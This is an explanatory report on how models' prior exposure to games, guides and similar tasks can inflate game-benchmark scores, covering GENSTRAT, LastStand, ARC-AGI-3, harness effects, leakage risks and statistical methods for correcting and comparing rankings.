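| Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

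The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models,

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For the fresh games, two models moved by one place and one by two places, so the sum of *d*² is 6 and *ρ* = 1 − 36/990 = 0.96. For the games without betting, *ρ* is 0.83. The researchers also built six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, and the combined ranking on these correlated with the original ranking at 0.95. LMArena's ranking correlated with the original at only 0.75, across eleven models.

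The ranking therefore reflects more than general quality as LMArena measures it. With LMArena's ranking held constant, results in the 50 games still predicted results in the six new games, with a correlation of 0.90, though the 95% interval is wide (0.34 to 1.00). The six games run on the same engine as the other 50 and also come with written rulebooks, so some of the agreement may come from a shared skill such as following long instructions.

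Most of the agreement in the table also comes from the gap between strong and weak models. Among the top five, the correlation with the original ranking falls to 0.70 for the fresh games and 0.30 for the games without betting. These are the models whose order people argue about, but five are too few to estimate the correlation reliably.

These results don't directly test whether overlap changes rankings, because all the games were new. A correlation of 0.96 shows that results on one set of unfamiliar games predict results on another, but not that chess or Pokémon would produce the same ranking. A different ranking in Pokémon wouldn't prove that overlap was responsible either, because the leading model also changed from game to game among the new games in OmniGameArena.

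The closest thing to a direct test compares the 50 games with Kuhn and Leduc, two simplified poker games that researchers have studied for decades. Shadarevian and colleagues reasoned that if models won by recognising poker, the usual ranking should appear most clearly in the games most like those two. After accounting for the games' complexity, they found no such pattern. This makes it less likely that recall of Kuhn and Leduc explains the ranking. But general poker advice, such as when to bluff, could help in all 50 games, however different they are from those two.

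A better test would use the same engine for well-known and new games. Kuhn and Leduc poker belong to the family of games that the generator covers, so the models could play them alongside new games of similar complexity. If the models' ranking changed much more between the well-known and new games than between two sets of new games, overlap would be a likely reason.

### New games with familiar parts

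Under the strict definition, a score on a new game is not inflated. But designers seldom invent every part of a game, and a model may already know the parts they reuse.

| New game | What no public text could have told the model | What the model may know from other games |
|---|---|---|
| TCG-Bench | What the 30 private cards do | When to attack and when to hold back in card games such as Magic: The Gathering |
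| A betting game from GENSTRAT | The best strategy under this exact set of rules | Bluffing, and estimating the strength of a hand |
| LastStand | Which tiles will fall | Staying on safe ground and watching for warning colours |

Such knowledge can help even in a newly generated game. One of the generated betting games has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, as Kuhn poker does, but the players know who holds the queen. In their written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 both worked out the theoretically correct strategy, which includes bluffing with the jack in 9 cases out of 13. The method for working this out is standard in game theory, although the numbers were new.

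In this case, GPT-6 Astra lost points by following the theory. Llama called every bet when it held the queen, so every bluff against that card lost six chips. GPT-6 Astra finished this game well below average, although it ranked first overall.

Shadarevian and colleagues accept this kind of transfer because they want to measure general strategic knowledge. Chen, Zhang and Zhai (2026) are more worried about it, and point out in *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* that new test items don't help if a model has already learned the solution pattern for that type of problem. Their own benchmark is open to the same objection, since its six levels follow the television series *Squid Game*. In one level, models cross a bridge by guessing which of two glass panels is safe at each step, and later players can learn from the mistakes of earlier ones. Summaries of that episode can teach a model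 why it is better to go last, although they can't reveal which panels are safe in the benchmark.

Whether such knowledge is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to predict how well a model will bargain in a new market, it makes sense to let the model use everything it knows about bargaining. But testing whether a model can discover a strategy without help requires a game whose parts are also unfamiliar, which a generator that recombines poker rules can't produce.

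### What testers give up

A generator can make many games with little effort, but they tend to resemble one another. All 50 of GENSTRAT's main games are short betting games for two players, and a model that excels at them may be poor at exploring a large world or keeping track of a goal for hours. Shadarevian and colleagues leave cooperative games, games with more than two players, and play that spans several deals to future work.

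New games also contain mistakes that players of an old game would have found long ago. The researchers found that 34 of the 50 generated rulebooks left out or misstated some detail. Both players in a match read the same faulty text, and when the researchers replayed 542 matches with corrected rules, no model moved between the top, middle and bottom groups. In a single-player game, no opponent faces the same unclear rule, so it lowers the model's score.

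Human results are also harder to get for obscure or new games. Millions of people play chess, so a tester can compare a model's level of play with theirs. TCG-Bench has no human scores yet. For the smaller betting games, perfect play can be the reference point instead.

### Publication starts the exposure again

Once a benchmark's paper and code are online, its games are no longer new. Costarelli and colleagues printed the rules of their nine games and released the code, and they did nothing to keep the material out of later training data except ask developers to leave it out. Lin and colleagues' web-exposure audit is also out of date, because anyone who repeated it today would find their paper.

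That paper even contains advice on how to play. Lin and colleagues had four models play LastStand for ten rounds of five attempts each. After every round, each model studied its attempts and wrote itself a short guide for the next round. A separate model rejected guides that relied on memorising the map. One piece of advice quoted in the paper is to stand still unless your own tile is red.

The table shows how much each model's best guide changed its survival time, in percentage points of the maximum. The researchers also tried the same guides in three altered versions of the game.

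| Model | Original game | Different random layout | Tiles fall in clusters | Falling tiles follow the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +64 | +28 | −17 | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +62 | −10 | −27 | −4 |
| GPT-5.5 | +54 | +29 | +42 | +1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +70 | +27 | −6 | +2 |

A guide of at most 1,200 tokens raised three of the four models from poor scores to nearly perfect ones. Choosing the best of ten rounds exaggerates the gains somewhat, and the models had the guides in the prompt instead of recalling them from training. Still, the experiment shows how much a model's score on a new game can rise when it has learned good advice about it.

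In the altered versions, changing the rules reduced that advantage more than changing the layout did. With a new layout but the same rules, three of the four models still did better with their old guides. When the rules changed so that tiles fell in clusters, standing still was no longer safe, and the guides hurt three of the models. The advice in GPT-5.5's guide, to move briefly and then look again, worked under both sets of rules. New rules can therefore make specific advice useless, but more general advice holds up under more changes.

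## What happens to a new game benchmark once developers aim at it?

Few people had heard of LastStand when Lin and colleagues published advice on how to play it. If a benchmark becomes famous, thousands of people have reason to write such advice and developers have reason to train for the test. This happened unusually fast with ARC-AGI-3, the set of visual puzzle games without instructions. No leading model scored even 1% when it came out in March 2026, but one scored 100% in November.

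### How attention becomes overlap

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC benchmarks, noted in its review of 2025 that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported scores on the older ARC puzzles when they released models (ARC Prize, 2025). The 2026 competition then offered $2 million in prizes, and entrants had to publish their code to collect any of it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, counts 8,466 teams, 98,208 entries and 708 papers, up from 1,455 teams, 15,154 entries and 90 papers a year earlier.

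ARC Prize also helped people learn from one another. After awarding the first prizes for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize (2026) explained how the three best entries worked and suggested that newcomers start by copying one. It had earlier reviewed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Developers can also use a list of their model's typical errors to decide what to fix.

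Developers can also make their own practice material, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this works for the older puzzles. A model invents new puzzles of the same type and tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats this, possibly for millions of puzzles. Nvidia's team won the 2025 competition with a small model and synthetic puzzles, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

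Much of this code and discussion ends up on the public web, where crawlers can collect it to train the next generation of models. Those models may do better, which draws more attention to the benchmark.

Some of the techniques that spread this way are useful elsewhere. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best ideas from harnesses will also be built into models. A higher score from the next model may therefore reflect better general methods as well as familiarity with the test.

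### What the colour code revealed

In 2025, ARC Prize saw signs of this process in its older puzzles when Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number code for colours without having been told it.

ARC Prize took this as a sign of a new kind of overfitting. The private puzzles all differed from the public ones, so a model couldn't repeat a memorised answer. But they were similar enough that training on many public puzzles could give a model an advantage on the private ones. ARC Prize believed this was helping models, but didn't know by how much.

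Gemini's use of the colour code shows that material about a benchmark can reach a model and affect how the model reads the test. The code is public, so a model could have learned it from an ordinary web crawl. Gemini's use of it therefore doesn't show that Google trained for the test or that any private puzzle leaked.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to leave a model less to recall. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The model learns from the prompt that this is a game and that the goal is to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning.

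The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects such as keys, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers also tried to avoid similarities with existing video games. They considered two of their own games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

There are three sets of games:

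| Set | Games | How testers use them | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone can play them | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize tests commercial models over the internet | ARC Prize, and the companies whose models it tests |
| Fully private | 55 | Competition entries play them offline | ARC Prize and a few partners |

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one. The private games are also harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less. One of the June prizewinners found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the score on the private ones.

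This design makes one common check for contamination less useful. If a model does better on published test items than on private ones, testers often suspect that it was trained on the published ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but the public games are easier, which alone could explain the gap.

### Why knowing the rules would be worth so much

ARC-AGI-3 scores each completed level by comparing the number of actions the model took with a human baseline:

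level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

For the baseline, ten members of the public try each game for the first time. On each level, ARC Prize ranks those who finish by how few actions they used and takes the middle person's count, or the higher count if two people share the middle. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

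Suppose a model completes four of the five levels. It matches the human baseline on the first two and takes twice as many actions on the next two. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 31.7%

If the model had known the rules beforehand and matched the human baseline on all four levels, it would have scored 10/15, or 66.7%. This is more than double its actual score, and the model wouldn't have needed to complete another level. The baseline includes the actions people take to work out the rules, so a model that already knows them has a large advantage.

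### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows the best-known results of 2026. The March, July and September scores are for the semi-private games.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

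Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models tested at launch. In early December, Faisal reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on that harness and 97.5% on an adapted one.

Faisal also reports the competition results, which ARC Prize announced on December 4. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 prize for a score of 100%. The entries ran without internet access and on limited hardware, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the commercial models.

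The squared formula makes progress look more sudden than it may be. A model that completed every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the human baseline would score about 7.8%. If it needed only 1.26 times as many, it would score about 63%. In this example, the model uses 65% fewer actions and its score rises eightfold. (GPT-5.6 Sol's low score also reflects levels that it never completed.)

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

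*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a measure can undermine it. ARC-AGI-3 provides an example of each.

- *Regressional*: every measure includes some luck, so choosing the highest scores also selects for good luck. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reran every game on which their harness scored below 80, using a different model or more reasoning, and kept the better result. If a game is equally likely to give 60 or 80 points, keeping the better of two runs raises the average from 70 to 75 without any improvement in play.
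- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds in the normal range can break down at the extremes. People who need fewer actions have usually understood the game sooner, but a model that finishes a 20-action level in two has probably found a bug. ARC-AGI-3 therefore gives no extra credit beyond 1.15 times the human efficiency.
- *Causal*: understanding a game raises the score, but raising the score in some other way doesn't produce understanding. With a harness built by researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness supplied a strategy that suited some games, and the model was no better at finding one for the rest.
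- *Adversarial*: people who know how the measure works can act to raise it for their own purposes. To show how easy this would be, ARC Prize released a program that replays recorded human solutions and scores 100% on the public games. A developer who wanted a headline could do something similar without saying so.

ARC Prize never includes public-game scores on its official leaderboard. These examples explain why, but they don't explain the rise in scores on the semi-private games, which could have come from better harnesses, greater ability, training on similar games or leaked games.

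### How much did the harness add?

In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 and found two problems with the official harness, according to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of what the model had done but not why. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

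OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings to keep the model's reasoning and condense old messages instead of deleting them. The model also produced a sixth as many tokens. The report adds that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

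The harness also made a big difference on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves, with one that preserves the model's reasoning in a similar way to OpenAI's. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
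|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness even with reasoning effort set to "none".

Constantin also points out that many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points more than Sol. The adapted harness added another 37 points.

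Those 37 points aren't inflation as defined here, because the adapted harness contains no information about any game. They are also some evidence against recall. A model that had memorised the rules would need its own earlier reasoning less, yet GPT-6 Astra did much worse without it. This isn't conclusive, since even a player who knows the rules has to keep track of a plan.

### General ability or practice on similar games?

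The other 55 points must come from differences between the two models. GPT-6 Astra may be better at working out unfamiliar games in general, or OpenAI may have trained it on many games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. Either would raise the score on games the model had never seen.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This shows that the model worked out rules during play, but it could have learned to do this by practising on similar games.

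Results on other new games are more informative, though mixed. In the text games with hidden rules that Battleday and colleagues wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, won 18 of 70, and Claude Opus 5 won 50. Newer models therefore seem better at discovering rules even in games without coloured grids, although these two models come from different companies.

In the generated betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues, however, GPT-6 Astra finished only just ahead of GPT-5.4, which scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. This is partly because both models played the smaller games almost perfectly, which left little room for improvement. The games also come with complete rulebooks, so they don't test whether a model can discover rules. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice on similar games.

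The competition shows how much deliberate preparation can raise scores. On the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. All of these teams openly built their systems for ARC puzzles.

Developers can also prepare for the benchmark without training on its games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. It runs a compressed open model that tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games. One of the submissions used weights from reinforcement learning, but Frieder credits the results to a combination of many choices.

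Tufa Labs had a similar experience. Its winning entry in June let a small open model write and run Python code to explore each game. The team reported that hand-made tools hurt performance, and that most of the improvement came from better base models and from showing the model pictures as well as text.

*ARC-AGI-3* treats training on lookalike games as a form of overfitting, and its official leaderboard is meant for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. ARC Prize can enforce this for the harness because it controls the harness, but it can't enforce it for a commercial model's training data. A tester could look for signs of such training by giving successive models hidden-rule games in several formats, such as text, sound and coloured grids. If scores rose much more on the grids than on the other formats, practice on similar games would be a likely reason.

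### Could the private games have leaked?

ARC Prize keeps its semi-private games secret from the public, but to test a commercial model it has to send them to the company that runs the model. Every screen of the game passes through the company's computers, along with the model's moves. If the company stores these records, they could later end up in training data, even if nobody intends it. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges a small risk of leakage for this reason.

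How a company uses stored prompts depends on its terms. In June 2026, ARC Prize withheld its private games over Anthropic's data-retention terms. Withholding games protects them for future tests but leaves the public without an independent score for the model in question. Companies don't necessarily train on the data they retain, so the decision is evidence only of a risk that the games would leak.

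The fully private games are better protected because competition entries run offline, so the developer of an entry's model receives no screens. In the December results, an offline system scored 72.56% on hidden games, which shows that a high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require leaked games. A commercial model's high score could still come from a leak, but there is less need to assume one.

GPT-6 Astra's efficiency is harder to interpret. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which could be because it had seen the games before or because it worked out the rules faster than people do.

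ARC Prize has data that could help separate these possibilities. For each game, it estimates the fewest actions a player would need after fully understanding the rules. First-time players normally need more, because they use some actions to find out what the keys do. If a model regularly made the best possible moves from the start, without testing anything, prior knowledge would be the most likely explanation. If it tried out the controls first and then became efficient, it was probably learning during the game.

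As another check, ARC Prize could compare scores on the semi-private and fully private sets. Running an open model on both offline would show how much they differ in difficulty. If a commercial model did better on the semi-private games than on the fully private ones by much more than that difference would explain, it might have learned something about the semi-private games. But running a commercial model on the fully private games over the internet would expose those games too, so ARC Prize could do this only once without weakening its best-protected set.

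Faisal reports that ARC Prize instead plans to launch a replacement, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require a player to invent new ideas. Developers will have had little chance to practise on similar tasks before the first scores come out, so preparation should affect those scores less than later ones. But if the harness discards what a model has worked out, the first scores may still understate what the model can do, as GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on ARC-AGI-3 did.

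## How can models with different exposure be compared fairly?

ARC-AGI-4 may give developers games that models haven't learned about, but most comparisons involve older games that some models know more about than others. Two models may differ in when their training ended, which websites their developers collected, and whether anyone trained them on the game itself. The same score can therefore reflect different combinations of skill and prior knowledge of the game.

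Even small differences in training data can matter. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared two chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, both fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA (trained further on a smaller set of chosen examples). In one test, the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Vicuna's fine-tuning data contained 33 examples of this task, and Vicuna improved on LLaMA by 10.6%. Alpaca's data contained none, and it improved by 3.1%. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so the 33 examples may not explain the whole gap.

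### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs models A and B on a famous game and on a matched game, which has similar rules and difficulty but is little documented. People new to both games also play them. The invented scores are percentages of games won.

| Player | Famous game | Matched game | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| First-time human players | 80 | 70 | 10 |

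The people know neither game, so their drop of 10 points is an estimate of how much harder the matched game is. Any further drop in a model's score may come from losing what it knew about the famous game:

estimated inflation = (model's drop) − (human drop)

This gives an inflation of 30 − 10 = 20 points for A and 10 − 10 = 0 for B. Without it, A would score 50 instead of 70 on the famous game and B would still score 60, so A would trail B by 10 points instead of leading by 10.

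The human results don't affect this new ranking. Each model's corrected score is its matched-game score plus the same human drop (40 + 10 for A and 50 + 10 for B), so the models rank as they do on the matched game. The tester does need the human results to say how much of A's 70 is inflation. Without them, the tester could only say that A's score is inflated by 20 points more than B's.

### What the subtraction assumes

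These estimates assume that the people are new to the famous game. Someone who has never played Super Mario Bros. may still have watched a friend play it. If such knowledge accounted for 8 of the 80 points people scored, the real difference in difficulty between the games would be only 2 points. The estimated inflation would then be 28 points for A and 8 for B.

The models also have to be new to the matched game. If A had learned something about it, its score of 40 would be too high and the estimate of its inflation too low.

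The hardest assumption to check is that the matched game is harder for the models by the same amount as for people. Model A might misread the matched game's graphics, for example, and lose 20 points for a reason unrelated to its training text. Using several matched pairs helps, because if model A dropped much further than model B in ten pairs with different graphics and controls, trouble with one game's graphics wouldn't explain it.

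The subtraction also treats a 10-point drop from 80 as equivalent to a 10-point drop from 50. The tester could instead assume that the matched game reduces every player's score by the same proportion, or every player's odds of winning by the same factor. People win 4 games per loss in the famous game and 2.33 in the matched game, so their odds fall by a factor of 1.71.

| What is the same for people and models | A's inflation | B's inflation |
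|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | 20 | 0 |
| Proportional drop in score | 24 | 3 |
| Proportional drop in odds | 17 | −3 |

A's score is clearly more inflated than B's under all three assumptions, but the estimate of exactly zero inflation for B depends on which assumption the tester picks.

If a tester can't find people who are new to the game, a model's results on other benchmarks can serve as a rough reference. Epoch AI plots models' scores on Earthborne Rangers against its index of general capability. A model above the trend line plays the game better than expected for its general capability. If A were far above the line in a famous game, exposure would be one possible reason, but A might also be good at that type of game.

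### How many games are enough?

Luck affects every win rate. If a player wins a share *p* of *n* independent games, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the random error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The estimate of A's inflation combines four win rates, so it contains the random error of all four. With *n* games for each,

standard error = √((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / *n*) = √(0.82 / *n*)

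With 20 games per win rate, the standard error of A's inflation is 20 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the inflation could be anywhere from −20 to 60 points. With 100 games per win rate, the interval runs from 2 to 38 points.

The next table shows how many games the tester needs for each win rate. The third column gives the number at which the 95% interval just excludes zero if the results come out exactly as in the example. A test with that many games would miss a real difference of that size about half the time, so the last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting it.

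| Claim | Difference | Games for the interval to exclude zero | Games for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B in the famous game | 10 points | 173 | 354 |
| B beats A in the matched game | 10 points | 189 | 385 |
| A's score is inflated | 20 points | 79 | 161 |
| A's score is more inflated than B's | 20 points | 91 | 185 |

Showing that the ranking reverses takes the most games, because both 10-point differences have to be real. The human results are also hard to collect, because 161 first attempts at each game require 161 people who have never played it.

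Many published comparisons are smaller than this. GameLab's *AI Model Leaderboard* reports 80 games of gin rummy for each model. Claude Opus 4.6 won 69 of them, Gemini 3 Pro won 55 and GPT-5.2 won 48. Gemini's win rate is 9 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24, so their order could easily be due to luck. Claude's lead of 17.5 points over Gemini is more secure, with an interval from about 5 to 30.

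Scale Labs uses a stricter rule for its leaderboard on a difficult exam, ranking one model above another only if their separate 95% intervals don't overlap. Under that rule, Claude and Gemini would tie at gin rummy, because Claude's interval starts at 78.7% and Gemini's ends at 78.9%. The rule prevents many false claims about rankings but also hides some real differences. Calculating an interval for the difference between the two models' scores is better.

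More runs reduce only the error from luck. A thousand runs of one matched pair would measure the drop between those two games precisely, but they wouldn't show whether A's scores are inflated in other famous games. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but a model that repeats the same moves in an unchanging game adds little information with each run.

### Giving every model the same guide

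A tester can give every model the same information about a game instead of estimating how much each has already learned. For *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) had 17 models compete in eight games, including Othello, Pong and Texas hold'em. Each pair of models played 20 matches of every game and took turns going first. The prompt contained the full rules and strategies from human tutorials, so that the models would depend less on what they had learned in training.

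The prompts weren't identical, however. Lin, Roberts and colleagues gave reasoning models looser instructions because they found that strict step-by-step directions could worsen those models' performance.

In the worked example, suppose a guide to the famous game raises A's score from 70 to 72 and B's from 60 to 74. With the same advice, B would lead, which agrees with the corrected ranking. But the tester would be measuring how well the models apply a strategy, and could not tell which is better at discovering one. A might also know useful things that the guide leaves out.

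TextQuests, by Phan and colleagues, is the largest experiment of this kind with games that people have discussed for decades. Models played text adventures with and without hint booklets. The hints for a control panel at a dam in Zork I, for example, explain in turn that the player can turn a bolt, needs the wrench and has to activate the panel. In both conditions, the models also received the text of the printed extras sold with the games, since some puzzles depend on it.

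With the hints, GPT-5 finished five of the 25 games. Without them, no model finished any. The hints also separated models that had seemed about equally good:

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% |

These four models scored within 2.3 points of each other without hints, but their scores were spread over 28 points with hints. Yet the ranking of all 22 models hardly changed. The same three models were the top three in both conditions, and Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores, is 0.95.

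The step limit doesn't explain the effect of the hints. When Phan and colleagues let GPT-5 play for 800 steps instead of 500, it reached 41.2% without hints and 74.7% with them, so the gap stayed about the same. Newer models may gain less from hints, since GPT-6 Astra already earned about two thirds of the points in the similar Jericho games.

The stable ranking suggests that unequal knowledge of the hints wasn't the main reason these models scored differently. But if some models were better at finding the relevant hint, they had more usable information than the others, even though all of them had the same booklet.

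A tester can use a quiz to check whether a model understands the text it is given. *TextCraft* (2026), which uses a strategy game played through text, asked nine models 200 questions about recorded positions, such as how many soldiers the player has. All nine got at least 96% right, although they played very differently. GPT-6 Astra answered every question correctly and won 96 of its 100 tournament games. Trouble reading the game state therefore can't explain much of the difference in play. A similar quiz about a hint booklet, with the booklet in the prompt, would show whether each model could find the hints it needed.

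### Training every model on the same material

A more thorough approach is to give the models equal training before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this with 56 open models on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and GSM8K, a school mathematics test. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers increasingly began to describe training methods that could prepare a model for such tests.

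Newer models often train with more computing power, so the researchers allowed for that:

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *c* is the level at which models start to beat guessing. *α* is how quickly accuracy then rises. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

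The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material and tested the models again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before equal training | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Neither remaining gap was statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar tasks.

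To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately created an unfair advantage. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, which then beat the untouched versions by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups received the same further training, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test. So equal training can remove almost all of an advantage known to come from practice.

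Another experiment suggests that much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from familiarity with its format. On two other tests, newer models had no significant lead when the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. Practice with a game harness could similarly give a model an advantage, even in a game it has never read about.

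### Does equal training erase real differences?

Suppose a newer model really was better at mathematics before the experiment. Training an older model on 600,000 problems might teach it the same skill, and the two would then score the same. The result would show that the models can become equally good, but not that they were equally good before the training.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accept this distinction and say that the method measures a model's *potential*. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, then compared the rankings using Kendall's *τ*:

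*τ* = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

After equal training, the average *τ* between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of pairs of models, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes some of the disagreement between rankings. But someone who wants to know how a model performs without extra training still needs the original scores.

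The choice of training material also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

One way to compare models fairly needs only one example with a known answer. The model practises on that example, then trains on the test questions without seeing their answers, earning a reward when it gives the answer it produces most often. In reported scores, versions of Qwen2.5-Math fine-tuned for reasoning led the original by an average of 27 points. After this training, the average gap almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its advantage.

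### Would equal training work for games?

A tester could fine-tune A and B on guides to the famous game and records of people playing it. This would give both models the overlap, and the test would show which plays better once it knows the game. Training both on other games with the same harness would make them equally familiar with the format, but A would keep its extra knowledge of the famous game. The second option is closer to what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with questions from other exams.

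Wang and Heckel haven't yet tried their method on tasks that take many steps. Rewarding the most common answer would also work badly for most games, because several moves can be equally good and a popular move can be bad. A game's own score could provide the reward instead, but every practice run takes time, and a long adventure game would take far longer than a benchmark like GSM8K. Even on GSM8K, with a very small model, equal fine-tuning took about 32 times as long as testing alone, and Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as long as testing alone.

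Equal training is practical for small open models but often impossible for the leading commercial ones, which people most want to compare. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning, and their own study used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

A tester can still give closed models equal practice at a game and let them take notes, but this may barely reduce the differences in what they learned about it during training. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little sign of learning when models played Earthborne Rangers repeatedly.

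### Using games newer than the models

Testers can also choose games released after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Suppose A's cutoff is January, B's is July, and the matched game came out in April. B may have learned from guides to the game, while A couldn't have. B's score of 50 might then be inflated, and the reversed ranking would no longer be reliable.

The tester could add a game released in September, after both models' cutoffs. If B still beat A, guides to the matched game would be a less likely reason for B's lead on that game. Both models have to play the same new game, because if each played a different game released just after its own cutoff, the tester would again need human results to correct for difficulty.

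A recent text or game can still contain material that a model has seen before. Zhang and colleagues collected texts from 2025 so that models released earlier couldn't have trained on them. This rules out training on the texts themselves, but a chess article from 2025 may explain a very old opening. A remake of Pokémon Red could come out after a model's cutoff and still have much the same map. Some games also have public test versions or previews long before their release.

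Cutoff dates can also be misleading, because a developer may give the cutoff of the main training corpus but use newer material in later training phases.

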